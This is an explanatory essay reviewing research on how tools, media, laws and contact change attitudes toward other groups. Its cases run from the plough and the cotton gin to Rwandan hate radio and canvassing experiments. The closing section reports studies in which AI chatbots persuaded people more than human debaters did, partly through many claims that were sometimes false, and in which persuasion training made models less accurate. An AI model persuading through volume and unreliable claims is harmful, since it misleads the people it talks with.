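Philosophers of technology have described several ways that tools can change how people regard each other. A tool can give people new options. Once hospitals had mechanical ventilators, doctors could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, and they had to decide whether it was acceptable to take organs from it. A tool can also change the risks of an action, as when reliable contraception made pregnancy less likely and the taboo on sex outside marriage weakened. It can change relationships by altering who depends on whom, what people expect of each other and who has more power. It can also change perception. Parents who see an ultrasound image may start to think of the fetus as a separate being, or as a patient.

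Most technologies that change moral attitudes do so in more than one way. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, by Jeroen Hopster, Steffen Steinert and colleagues, examined four episodes of radical moral change and found a variety of mechanisms behind them. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) adds that a technology's moral effect depends on the concepts people bring to it, such as "brain death". Without that concept, a doctor would see someone on a ventilator as a patient and not as a possible donor.

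### The plough and women's place

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that beliefs about women's role came from the tools people farmed with. Men and women can both work a hoe, and a mother can put one down when a child needs her. A plough takes upper-body strength and a strong grip, whether to pull it or to control the animal pulling it, and small children are not safe around a team of oxen. Ploughed land also needs less weeding, which women and children usually did. So where people ploughed, men took over the fields, women worked at home, and people came to think of the home as women's natural place. The plough changed what husbands and wives expected of each other, and in Boserup's account those expectations remained even after people stopped farming.

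*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested whether women participate less in the economy in countries where more people's ancestors used the plough. It drew on the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of how the world's ethnic groups lived before industrialization. Of the 1,156 groups with usable records, 159 had the plough. The researchers matched the groups to a map of 7,612 present-day languages to estimate what share of each country's people descend from plough users. They then compared countries with similar incomes, climates and ancestral societies. Women's labor force participation, which averages 51%, was 12.4 percentage points lower in a country where everyone descends from plough users than in one where no one does. The share of firms with a woman among the main owners was 15.2 points lower.

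They also used opinion surveys. The table gives the estimated difference between a district where everyone descends from ploughing groups and one where nobody does.

| Outcome | Districts on the same continent | Districts in the same country |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the labor force | 17.7 points lower | 0.2 points lower |
| People who agree that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce | 19.3 points higher | 10.0 points higher |
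| Agreement that men make better political leaders (scale of 1 to 4) | 0.22 higher | 0.30 higher |

The right-hand column is the stricter test because it compares districts in the same country, which share national laws. The differences in attitude remain, although the one about scarce jobs is barely statistically significant. The difference in how many women work disappears. Alesina and colleagues suspect that a person's district is too imprecise a guide to ancestry, so they also used censuses from eight countries that record ethnicity. Among 4.5 million women, those from ploughing groups were 4 percentage points less likely to work than others in the same district, though there was no clear difference in Mongolia or the Philippines. The differences within countries are smaller than those between them, which suggests that much of the gap between countries comes from laws, industries or something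 else that everyone in a country shares.

Boserup could also have had the causes backward, because societies that already kept women at home may have adopted the plough more readily. Alesina and colleagues used geography to test this. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, but the two groups of crops are otherwise similar in yield and use. Attitudes toward women don't affect which crops the soil suits, so if descendants of people from wheat country hold less equal views, those views can't be the reason their ancestors had wheat land. The estimates from this method agreed with the earlier ones. But the method fails if wheat country shaped people's views by some route other than the plough, and the researchers could rule out only the routes they could measure, such as temperature, rainfall and slope.

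"On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" also examined the children of immigrants to the United States and Europe. Those whose ancestors farmed with ploughs held less equal views about men and women, and the women among them were less likely to work. This is good evidence that parents passed on beliefs, since these children grew up with the same schools, courts and employers as their neighbors.

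A man may think women belong at home without regarding them as disposable, and he may be devoted to his wife. The question about scarce jobs comes closer to disposability because it concerns whose interests should give way. Agreement ranged from 3.6% in Iceland to 99.6% in Egypt. The plough explains only part of that range and none of the differences within Western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors ploughed. It also did not stop attitudes from changing. The share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labor force rose from 25% in 1950 to 46% in 1970.

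### A machine that strengthened slavery

A machine that saves labor does not always make life better for the laborer, and American cotton is the standard example. Short-staple cotton grew well across the inland South, but its seeds clung to the fiber, and a worker needed about a day to clean a pound by hand. Eli Whitney's gin, patented in 1794, pulled the fiber through slots too narrow for the seeds and let one worker clean about fifty pounds a day. Planters could now profit from land where cotton had not been worth growing. They still needed people to plant, hoe and pick the crop, and they used enslaved people to do it.

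The United States had about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. Most of the increase came from births, so the movement of enslaved people is a better measure of demand than their total number. Slaveholders and traders took roughly a million people from the older slave states to the cotton frontier, often separating them from their families, and the prices buyers paid rose over the period.

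The gin's effect is hard to isolate because there was no comparable South without it. Demand for cotton from English mills was high, the federal government was driving Native nations off the land, and planters already had simpler gins for other kinds of cotton. Still, it is hard to see how the inland cotton boom could have come close to its actual size if workers had gone on picking out seeds by hand. By saving labor at one step, the gin increased the demand for labor at all the others. The law let planters meet that demand by buying people, whereas a shortage of free workers can push wages up.

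Slaveholders' public attitudes changed as well. Many in Thomas Jefferson's generation had called slavery an evil that they did not know how to end safely, but in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called it "a positive good". This fits the finding by Rai and his colleagues that people who imagine hurting a stranger for money then see less of a mind in him. But abolitionists were also attacking slavery more fiercely by the 1830s, which gave slaveholders another reason to defend it. The rising price of field hands did not improve slaveholders' regard for them, since it made a field hand's death a greater loss only to his owner.

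### Television in Indian villages

Broadcasts can change what people see and hear much faster than the plough and the cotton gin changed who did what work. Cable television spread through rural India around 2000. Its most popular programs were soap operas about urban families, in which women often had more education, fewer children and more say than women in the villages.

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) followed the same people in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003. Cable arrived in 21 of the villages during that time. The study compared changes in women's answers in those villages with changes in villages that already had cable or never got it. When cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. Some of these changes were about as large as the difference between women with five years more schooling and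 those with less. Before cable arrived, attitudes in the villages about to get it were not changing faster than elsewhere, which is evidence against the possibility that cable went to places where attitudes were already changing.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All you need is cable TV?*, reanalyzed the data and reproduced most of the results, but found no effect on women without education. The effect on tolerance of violence shrank when they combined the survey questions in a way they thought better fitted the theory. They also found errors in how the original study had measured school enrollment, and worried that the data were too thin to detect effects reliably, which is a reasonable concern given that only 21 villages changed.

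The main evidence is also what women told interviewers. After a year of watching city dramas, a woman may say wife-beating is wrong because she has changed her mind, or because she has learned that educated people disapprove of it. Jensen and Oster also found that women had fewer children after cable arrived, which is harder to explain by polite answers. But nobody observed whether husbands hit their wives less.

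### Hate radio and a radio drama in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists in Rwanda's Hutu majority organized the killing of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Few Rwandans had a television or read a newspaper, so most relied on radio for news. The most popular station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused.

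He used the fact that Rwanda's hills could leave one village with poor reception of RTLM while a similar village nearby had good reception. He calculated how much of each village could receive the signal, using the positions of the station's transmitters and software that models how radio waves travel. He measured violence by the number of people in each village whom prosecutors later charged with crimes in the genocide, in total about 77,000 for militia violence and 432,000 for less organized attacks. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with 12 to 13% more participants. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference, so radio in itself was not the cause.

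Militia violence was also higher in villages whose neighbors had good reception. Including this effect, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants to RTLM, or 10% of the total. Some 22,000 of them belonged to or assisted the militias, and 16,000 of those took part because of reception in neighboring villages. By these figures, the station accounted for about 29% of militia participants but only 7% of other participants. He thinks this fits interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited people face to face.

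The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed many perpetrators, concluded in 2007 that RTLM set off only a limited number of attacks and mostly encouraged people who were already involved. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II*, a comment on an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, quotes Straus's main claim that the messages "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence". The comment rightly points out that an estimate like Yanagizawa-Drott's cannot disprove this claim, because every village in the data was in a country at war whose government wanted Tutsis dead. Comparing those villages shows what better reception added to the killing, but not what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

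Gordon Danning raised a different problem in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). A map of where a signal reached does not show who owned a radio, who tuned in or who believed what they heard, so he argued that researchers should check such maps against qualitative evidence. If reception is a noisy measure of listening, the true effect of listening could well be larger than the estimate. But if hardly anyone in a village listened, the estimate must reflect something else about the village. The other station's lack of effect makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because the two stations' transmitters did not cover the same villages equally well.

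Even if the 10% figure is right, it doesn't show that the broadcasts made Hutus regard Tutsis as more disposable. RTLM made clear that the government would not punish people who killed Tutsis or took their property. A man who already wanted his neighbor's cattle could have joined in because he no longer risked punishment, without thinking any worse of his neighbor. Yanagizawa-Drott names both possibilities, but prosecution records aren't enough to tell them apart.

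Ten years later, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck asked Rwandans about their beliefs directly. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009) describes her trial in about a dozen communities. For a year, some groups listened to a radio drama about two villages that come into conflict and return to peace, while others listened to a drama about health. The dramas were assigned at random, so Paluck did not have to rely on hills to determine who heard which broadcast.

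The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, though it generally had more effect on their sense of what people in their community did and approved of. Listeners were no more likely than the comparison group to think that marriages between groups help to bring peace, which was one of the drama's messages. But they became less likely to say that parents should tell their children to marry only within their own group.

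The reconciliation drama also changed behavior. At the end of the year, each group received a stereo and a set of tapes to share. Groups that had heard the health drama tended to hand the stereo to a local official without much discussion. Groups that had heard the reconciliation drama argued more and were more likely to decide to look after it together. The trial covered only a dozen communities, and sharing a stereo is very different from protecting a neighbor from a militia. But it shows that a broadcast can change what people do together without changing most of their private beliefs. RTLM could have worked similarly, by persuading Hutus that everyone around them now accepted the killing.

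### Women leaders by quota

Laws can put people in contact with leaders they would not have chosen. A 1993 constitutional amendment required India's states to reserve a third of village council chief positions for women, and West Bengal chose the councils at random for each election. Lori Beaman and colleagues used this lottery in *Powerful Women* (2009). Because chance decided which villages got a woman chief, differences between the villages could not come from how progressive they had been beforehand.

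The researchers played villagers a recording of the same leader's speech in either a man's or a woman's voice. In villages that had never been required to have a woman chief, men rated the woman as less effective. In villages that had, this bias disappeared, and men also associated women less strongly with housework relative to leadership. Women villagers had been less biased to begin with and paid less attention to local politics, and their views changed less.

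Men in villages with a woman chief came to think better of women's competence, but when researchers asked them directly, they still preferred male leaders about as much as men elsewhere did. Even so, after two rounds of quotas, women were more likely to run for seats open to anyone, and more likely to win them. A better opinion of women's competence seems to be enough for a village to elect more of them, at least if some voters have only a weak preference for men.

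Recognizing that people are competent is a limited kind of regard, however. Plantation owners knew that field hands could work and still disregarded their interests. Quotas can correct a false belief that a group is incapable, which matters when people use that belief to excuse ignoring the group's interests. They do less to change people who already know the group is capable but don't care about its interests.

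### Hatred that lasted for centuries

The plough study suggests that parents can pass on a belief long after the reason for it has gone. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found something similar for hatred in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012). When the plague killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1348 and 1350, many townspeople blamed the Jews. They massacred their Jewish neighbors in some German towns but not in others. Voigtländer and Voth asked whether this difference predicted how the same towns behaved some six hundred years later.

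Towns that had massacred Jews during the plague era were about six times as likely as the others to have attacks on Jews in the 1920s. They also gave the Nazi Party more votes in 1928, deported more of their Jews after 1933 and sent more letters to *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic newspaper. The pattern held when the researchers compared towns close to each other, so regional differences in wealth or religion are less likely to explain it. Most of these towns had expelled their Jews by the sixteenth century, so for hundreds of years parents must have passed down hostility toward people their children had never met, perhaps through sermons, plays and church carvings.

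Attacks in the 1920s were rare everywhere, though, so "six times as likely" can mislead. Although a medieval massacre raised a town's risk, more than nine in ten of the towns that had one had no recorded attack in that decade.

The link largely vanished in towns that had belonged to the Hanseatic League, a network of trading cities in northern Europe, and in towns that grew quickly in the nineteenth century. Perhaps merchants who dealt with strangers every day had good reason to become more tolerant of them, which would fit Buchanan and Powell's view that people exclude outsiders less when dealing with them is safe and useful. A simpler explanation for the fast-growing towns is that newcomers may have outnumbered the old families, making these towns less antisemitic even if nobody's attitudes changed. Most societies can't replace their population, so population change of this kind would offer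 little help to anyone hoping to change attitudes by changing circumstances.

### Attitudes that changed within fourteen years

The German towns show how slowly an attitude can fade, but surveys have also recorded some attitudes changing quickly. The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have tracked American attitudes with data from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers test their own biases. Visitors state how much they like different groups, which measures explicit bias. They also take a timed test in which they sort faces or symbols together with pleasant and unpleasant words. If they are faster when "gay" shares a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, their score indicates an implicit bias against gay people.

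In 2022 Charlesworth and Banaji reported on more than 7.1 million tests taken between 2007 and 2020. Explicit bias fell for all six attitudes they studied, by between 22% for age and 98% for race. Implicit bias fell by 65% for sexuality, 26% for race and 25% for skin tone, but hardly changed for age, disability or body weight. The trends were broadly similar for men and women and across other demographic groups, so a change in who took the tests probably does not explain them.

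The 98% drop for race is the least reliable figure. By 2020 most Americans knew they were not supposed to admit to preferring one race, and some who reported no preference may only have learned to hide it. The timed test, which is harder to fake, showed a drop of about a quarter. But a person's score on that test only weakly predicts how they will treat others, and an average over millions of volunteers doesn't measure what they would give up to spare someone from harm. These data are good evidence that Americans' feelings about some groups changed within fourteen years, but much weaker evidence about whether they regard other people as disposable.

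Television, the internet, new laws and gay people coming out to their families all arrived in the same years, so it is hard to separate their effects on attitudes toward gay people. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate one cause by using the different dates at which American states legalized same-sex marriage. Anti-gay bias was already falling before legalization, and it fell roughly twice as fast afterward. But in the 15 states that had not legalized it themselves before the Supreme Court did so nationwide in 2015, bias rose after the ruling. A law may strengthen a norm when people see it as their own decision but provoke them when they see it as imposed by others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Indian lottery, because states that chose to legalize same-sex marriage already differed from those that didn't.

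More recent data suggest that the decline in anti-gay bias has partly reversed. Charlesworth and the psychologist Eli Finkel wrote in 2025 that the bias had been rising again in the Project Implicit data since about 2020, most steeply among the youngest adults. Gallup's polls, which do not depend on volunteers, show a similar turn, with the share of Americans who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable falling from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023. Implicit bias about sexuality had been falling faster than the other implicit biases, and the data up to 2020 gave little sign that this was about to stop.

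## How well do deliberate attempts to change such attitudes work?

Cable television changed attitudes toward wife-beating in rural India as a side effect, and researchers had to rely on accidents of timing to measure the change. Deliberate attempts to reduce prejudice are easier to measure, because researchers can randomly assign who gets the film, the class or the conversation. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) gathered 418 such experiments from 2007 to 2019. On average, the treatments reduced prejudice by d = 0.36, though the reviewers themselves doubt that figure. An effect of that size would move an American who rates Black people at a slightly cool 40 degrees on the feeling thermometer to about 48, just short of neutral.

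### Why small experiments find large effects

The average effect shrinks as the experiments get bigger.

| People who received the treatment | Number of experiments | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 74 | 0.61 |
| 26 to 34 | 74 | 0.42 |
| 35 to 48 | 75 | 0.37 |
| 49 to 77 | 70 | 0.34 |
| 78 or more | 73 | 0.19 |

The number of people in an experiment should not change how well a film works, so the larger effects in smaller experiments are more likely to come from publication bias. Journals prefer statistically significant results, and researchers leave the others unpublished. With 25 people in each group, a result is significant only if d is about 0.57 or higher. With 78 in each group, 0.32 is enough. If a film's true effect is 0.1, the smaller experiment will reach significance only if chance inflates the result almost sixfold, and readers will see only the experiments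 in which that happens.

Paluck and colleagues also fitted a line to the results and extended it to an imaginary experiment so large that chance plays no part. The line predicts an effect close to zero. Extrapolating that far is risky, and the largest experiments did find an effect, but even their 0.19 may be too high. The estimate fell sharply for one popular exercise, in which participants spend a few minutes imagining a pleasant conversation with a member of another group. An early experiment found an effect of 0.86, but when the Many Labs replication project repeated it with thousands of people, the effect was 0.10.

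About three-quarters of these experiments tested what the reviewers call light-touch interventions, which are cheap, easy to run and typically over in less than ten minutes. Only 8% of the light-touch experiments measured anything a day or more later, and 1% measured anything after a month. Just 7% of all the outcomes were measures of behavior, and nearly two-thirds of the experiments used college students. In a typical experiment, then, an undergraduate does an exercise about a group and rates that group more warmly a few minutes later. The warmer rating may reflect a change of attitude or a guess about what the experimenter wanted.

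Even less evidence supports the interventions that organizations buy. The review found only six experiments on diversity training, and the two large ones had an average effect size of 0.07.

### How quickly the effects fade

Calvin Lai and colleagues (2016) tested whether brief exercises have lasting effects on implicit racial bias. They gave more than 6,000 people one of eight real exercises or a sham, and measured bias with the kind of timed sorting test that Project Implicit uses. All nine lowered scores immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. Such scores predict behavior only weakly, but the study is still strong evidence that a measurement taken right after an exercise can't replace a later one.

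Paluck's review left out hostility between political parties, which researchers have since studied on a much larger scale. For the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2024) invited academics and activists to submit short online treatments and tested 25 of them on 32,059 Americans. They reported every result, including the failures. Many of the treatments reduced animosity toward the other party. The most effective ones introduced likable people with opposing views or stressed an identity that both sides share. Some of these reductions were still detectable two weeks later, but they were smaller.

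Fewer treatments reduced support for undemocratic practices, and the most effective ones used different methods. They corrected false beliefs about what the other side wanted, or showed what happens when a democracy collapses. A treatment can therefore make people like their opponents more without reducing their support for undemocratic practices.

Repeating a treatment may not stop its effect from fading. *Why depolarization is hard*, by Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood (2025), pooled results for 77 treatments from earlier studies of American partisans. On average, a treatment raised warmth by 5.4 points on the thermometer, and the effect faded within two weeks. In the paper's own experiments, people received several treatments at once or were treated again later, but neither approach made the change much larger or longer-lasting.

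### Bringing groups together

The oldest alternative to a brief exercise in thinking differently about outsiders is to have people meet them. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between groups can reduce prejudice under certain conditions, an idea known as the contact hypothesis. The groups should have equal status within the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it, and have the support of authorities, law or custom. Daily contact between a plantation household and its cook met none of these conditions as Allport meant them.

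For decades, the evidence that contact between groups reduces prejudice looked very strong. Pettigrew and Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006) combined 515 studies with about 250,000 participants. In 94% of the samples, people who had more contact with a group were less prejudiced against it, and the average effect was equivalent to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations. The benefit seemed to extend beyond the people someone had met to their whole group. It also appeared where Allport's conditions were missing, so the conditions looked helpful but not essential.

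Only 5% of those studies were experiments, however. Most were surveys that compared people who had more contact with people who had less. Prejudice could explain the lack of contact in such surveys, since a man who dislikes immigrants will avoid making immigrant friends. Pettigrew and Tropp replied that the more rigorous studies had found larger effects, which one would not expect if self-selection explained everything. But *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) found only eight studies in the collection that had assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. Only three of the eight concerned contact between races.

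Paluck, Green and Green added newer work and work from other fields, which brought the number of studies that met this standard to 27. The average effect was 0.39, close to the original figure, but it was much weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice. None of the studies examined interracial contact among people over 25, although Allport developed his theory from the desegregation of American homes and workplaces. They concluded that it was still unsettled whether contact works as a policy.

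Since then, many more researchers have begun to preregister their experiments, publicly stating what they will measure before they see the results. This makes it harder to hide a failed experiment or switch to a more flattering outcome. For *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025), the economist Matt Lowe searched three public registries and found results for 41 contact experiments with 39,623 participants. In the 25 that isolated the effect of contact from the rest of the program, the average effect was 0.08. If half of a group would hire an outgroup member without any contact, an effect of that size would raise the share to 54%.

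Lowe could not find results for another 12 experiments that qualified. Some may be unfinished, but if others found no effect and were never written up, even 0.08 is an overestimate. He also found that in-person experiments meeting all four of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest. In Norway, for example, the army randomly assigned recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of basic training. The recruits had the same rank, tasks and officers. Those who lived with members of ethnic minorities came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to say that immigrants make Norway a better place to live.

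When experimenters vary one of Allport's conditions and hold the others constant, contact tends to work better when that condition is met. The conditions therefore seem helpful but not sufficient. Lowe's model predicts that about three in four future programs will have a positive effect, and the rest will do nothing or make matters worse.

### Teammates and opponents

Some kinds of behavior can change a lot even when the average effect is 0.08. In northern Iraq, Salma Mousa (2020) randomly assigned amateur Christian footballers displaced by the Islamic State to all-Christian teams or teams mixed with Muslims. Teammates spent about 28 hours together. Six months after the program, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to be training with Muslims. They were also more likely to vote for a Muslim on another team for a sportsmanship award.

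Mousa detected no change away from the pitch. Christians who had played with Muslims were no more likely to visit a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul, attend a mixed social event or donate to a mixed charity, and their stated attitudes did not clearly improve. The 49-point difference may partly reflect convenience, since a man on a mixed team will train with Muslims if the team keeps meeting. The award is better evidence that players' regard for Muslims changed, but it went to a player in the same league, so it does not show a change toward strangers.

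Before his review, Lowe ran his own trial, published in 2021. He recruited 1,261 young men from different castes in India and randomly chose some to play in month-long cricket leagues. He also randomized the castes of their teammates and opponents, so he could separate the effect of playing with men of other castes from that of playing against them. When the men later picked a team for a future match, those whose teammates had all come from other castes chose about 50% more players from other castes. They also formed more friendships with men of other castes and traded with them more. Some of these men had not been their teammates, but the effect was weaker with them, and all of them belonged to the same village circles.

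Playing against men of other castes brought no such benefits. The estimated effects were mostly negative but imprecise, and Lowe had not named this comparison in advance, so it is uncertain whether opponents came to regard each other worse. But the trial makes it unlikely that time on the same field is enough by itself to bring the benefits. It also fits the basketball experiments by Kurzban and his colleagues, in which students sorted men less by race once shirts showed each man's team. The change among Lowe's cricketers went beyond sorting, to whom they befriended and chose.

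Lowe also paid some teams for their joint performance and others for each man's own performance. Individual pay gave teammates a reason to compete with each other, but it did not undo the benefit of playing together, because they still needed each other to win. Arkadev Ghosh (2023) found similar evidence at a factory in the Indian state of West Bengal, where he randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu teams or to teams that included Muslims. Where the work required constant coordination, mixing the teams lowered output but improved Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims. Where people could work more or less alone, mixing affected neither output nor attitudes. An employer who wants to protect output might therefore mix only the teams in which mixing does not improve attitudes.

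Contact can appear to reduce discrimination when separation has increased it. In northern Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren (2018) taught computer skills to young Christian and Muslim men for 16 weeks, in classes that were either mixed or limited to one religion. Afterward the men divided real money with partners from both religions. Men from mixed classes discriminated less than men from single-religion classes, but mainly because men from single-religion classes discriminated more than men who took no class. The single-religion classes made men more generous to everybody, but most of all to people of their own religion. However, Lowe found no such harm on average across five experiments that allowed the comparison.

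Researchers disagree about whether contact changes behavior more easily than attitudes. Paluck and colleagues noticed that several of the best field trials, including those in Iraq and Nigeria, changed what people did but not what they said they felt. Lowe compared different outcomes within the same experiments and found the reverse. Effects on real choices, such as dividing money, were almost a tenth of a standard deviation smaller than effects on survey answers. This may be partly because people can give a tolerant answer without sacrificing anything. The football and cricket results also concern choices that required little sacrifice from the players. A captain who picks a good bowler from another caste has recognized that the man is useful, but this doesn't show what the captain would give up to protect him from harm.

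### Conversations on a doorstep

A 2014 paper in *Science* reported that a single conversation with a gay canvasser could soften voters' views on same-sex marriage, and that the change persisted up to nine months later. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who were planning a similar study, found irregularities in the data, and the journal retracted the paper in 2015. They then ran the kind of experiment the paper had claimed to describe.

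In Broockman and Kalla (2016), canvassers visited voters in Miami and talked with a randomly chosen group about transgender people and with the rest about recycling. The conversations about transgender people lasted about ten minutes. Canvassers asked voters for their opinions and listened to the answers, then asked them to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different and to consider whether that experience helped them understand what transgender people go through. In later surveys that appeared unrelated to the visit, these voters were more tolerant than the recycling group by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the difference lasted for at least three months.

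That is a remarkable effect for a ten-minute conversation, and what the two people talked about mattered much more than contact between groups. Transgender canvassers were about as effective as the others. Lowe reanalyzed the data and found that meeting a transgender canvasser added about 0.1 at the first follow-up and nothing clear after that. In a later experiment about immigration, voters who met an immigrant canvasser became very slightly less tolerant than voters who met a non-immigrant one.

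Kalla and Broockman (2020) ran three more field experiments, about transgender people and unauthorized immigrants, to find out which part of such conversations changes attitudes. In one experiment, some canvassers only presented arguments for including immigrants, while others also exchanged personal stories with the voter and didn't judge what the voter said. The arguments alone had no effect, but adding the stories made voters less hostile for at least four months. Lowe puts the effects at roughly half the size of those in Miami, and Kalla and Broockman's own estimate for the immigration experiment is lower still, at d = 0.08.

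They suggest that people resist persuasion when they feel attacked or judged, and that exchanging stories gives them less to resist. The experiment supports combining stories with a lack of judgment, but it can't separate their effects because canvassers added both together. Paluck and colleagues also point out that asking voters to imagine another person's situation and telling them about it did not have additive effects. In 2023, Kalla and Broockman found the most consistent support for letting people hear about the experiences of someone in the outgroup. So a full exchange of stories may not be necessary, provided that the listener does not feel attacked.

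These conversations are expensive because they require trained canvassers. They also require voters who are willing to open the door and talk to a stranger, and the attitudes of people who refuse may be harder to change.

### What makes a change last

Few experiments have followed people for months, and those that have differ from each other in many ways, so any explanation of why some changes last is tentative. The simplest one, that lasting change takes more time together, looks wrong. In another study of Norwegian recruits, men who shared rooms with women for eight weeks had more egalitarian views at the end of boot camp, but the difference had disappeared six months later. A training program in Afghanistan brought local people and migrants together for more than 300 hours without changing how locals regarded or treated migrants, whereas ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami had more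 effect.

One plausible difference is how much of the thinking people do themselves. The Miami voters had to recall their own experiences and say aloud what they concluded from them, whereas a soldier can share a barracks room for weeks without considering what he thinks of his roommate's group. In a study by Duncan Webb (2024) in Chennai, India, people chose workers to deliver their groceries. Those in the comparison group were 32% less likely to hire a transgender worker than another worker, but those who first discussed the choice with two neighbors did not discriminate. A film, game or piece of software is more likely to have a lasting effect if it gets people to work out a position and state it than if it only shows them the right one.

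The neighbors mattered too, because most of what they said was in favor of transgender workers. People who change their minds alone return to a group that has not changed, which may lead them to change back. On Twitter, Kevin Munger (2017) used automated accounts to rebuke white men who had repeatedly harassed others with a racist slur. Rebukes worked only when they came from accounts that seemed to belong to white men with many followers, and the effect wore off over two months. Some of the men became more abusive. One message from a respected group member can reveal a norm, but the norm will not last unless other members keep enforcing it.

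Programs that involve a whole community may avoid this problem. Christopher Grady and colleagues (2023) studied Nigerian communities where farmers and herders were fighting over land. In ten communities, an 18-month program trained local leaders in mediation, held public discussions, and gave mixed committees $27,000 to spend on projects such as boreholes. People in these communities reported better attitudes and felt safer than people in five communities outside the program, and herders came to the farmers' markets more often. Most residents had not taken part themselves, so they probably responded to what they saw others doing. Fifteen communities are too few for much confidence, but the result fits Paluck's radio trial in Rwanda, where listeners' sense of the local norm changed more than their private beliefs did.

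People also need a reason to keep dealing with each other after the program ends. The footballers in Mousa's study still had a sport to play, and their new behavior lasted as part of it. An online exercise usually ends when the participant closes the window, and the participant has no occasion to act on the intended attitude during the rest of the week. Anyone judging a new medium should therefore ask what its users will do differently the next day and with whom they will do it.

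Even a lasting change may be limited to the people someone has met. In the experiments that allow a comparison, Lowe found that contact affected attitudes and behavior toward the outgroup as a whole by 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations less than it affected outcomes that included the people participants had met. Anujit Chakraborty, Lowe and colleagues (2024) had Hindus work for six days either with the same Muslim or with a different Muslim each day. Working with the same partner produced stronger friendships and business ties. Only working with different partners changed what Hindus believed about Muslims in general, and neither arrangement changed how they treated Muslims in general. Audiences may likewise see a single appealing character as an exception to his group.

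New media can also look more effective than they are. Across the experiments in Lowe's review, online contact had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than in-person contact did. Perhaps people are less anxious typing to a stranger than meeting one. But six of the seven online experiments involved supporters of rival political parties, who may be easier to reconcile than religious or ethnic groups. Online participants may also be quicker to give the answers they think the researcher wants. To test whether the medium itself makes the difference, researchers could randomly assign people to have the same conversation online or face to face. Weeks later, they could measure the effect with a seemingly unrelated survey, as Broockman and Kalla did, and also have participants choose whether to give up money to spare an outsider a loss.

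## Can talking with an AI change how people regard others?

Unlike the canvassers in Miami, who could each talk to only one voter at a time, a chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, at any hour, for very little money. If it could do what the canvassers did, it might change attitudes across a whole country, for better or worse. Researchers have begun to test this only in the past few years, and most of their experiments concern opinions about policies or facts rather than attitudes toward people.

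### How persuasive current systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

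The human persuaders ranged from ordinary internet workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them and then tried again.

| Persuader | Average shift toward the statement, compared with the control group |
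|---|---|
| Internet workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament for internet workers | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters who had studied the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters who had studied it. The claims did not have to be true, and participants who heard a larger share of false ones were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

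In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. Where training and instructions made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. A company that rewards a chatbot for changing minds may therefore unintentionally make it less truthful.

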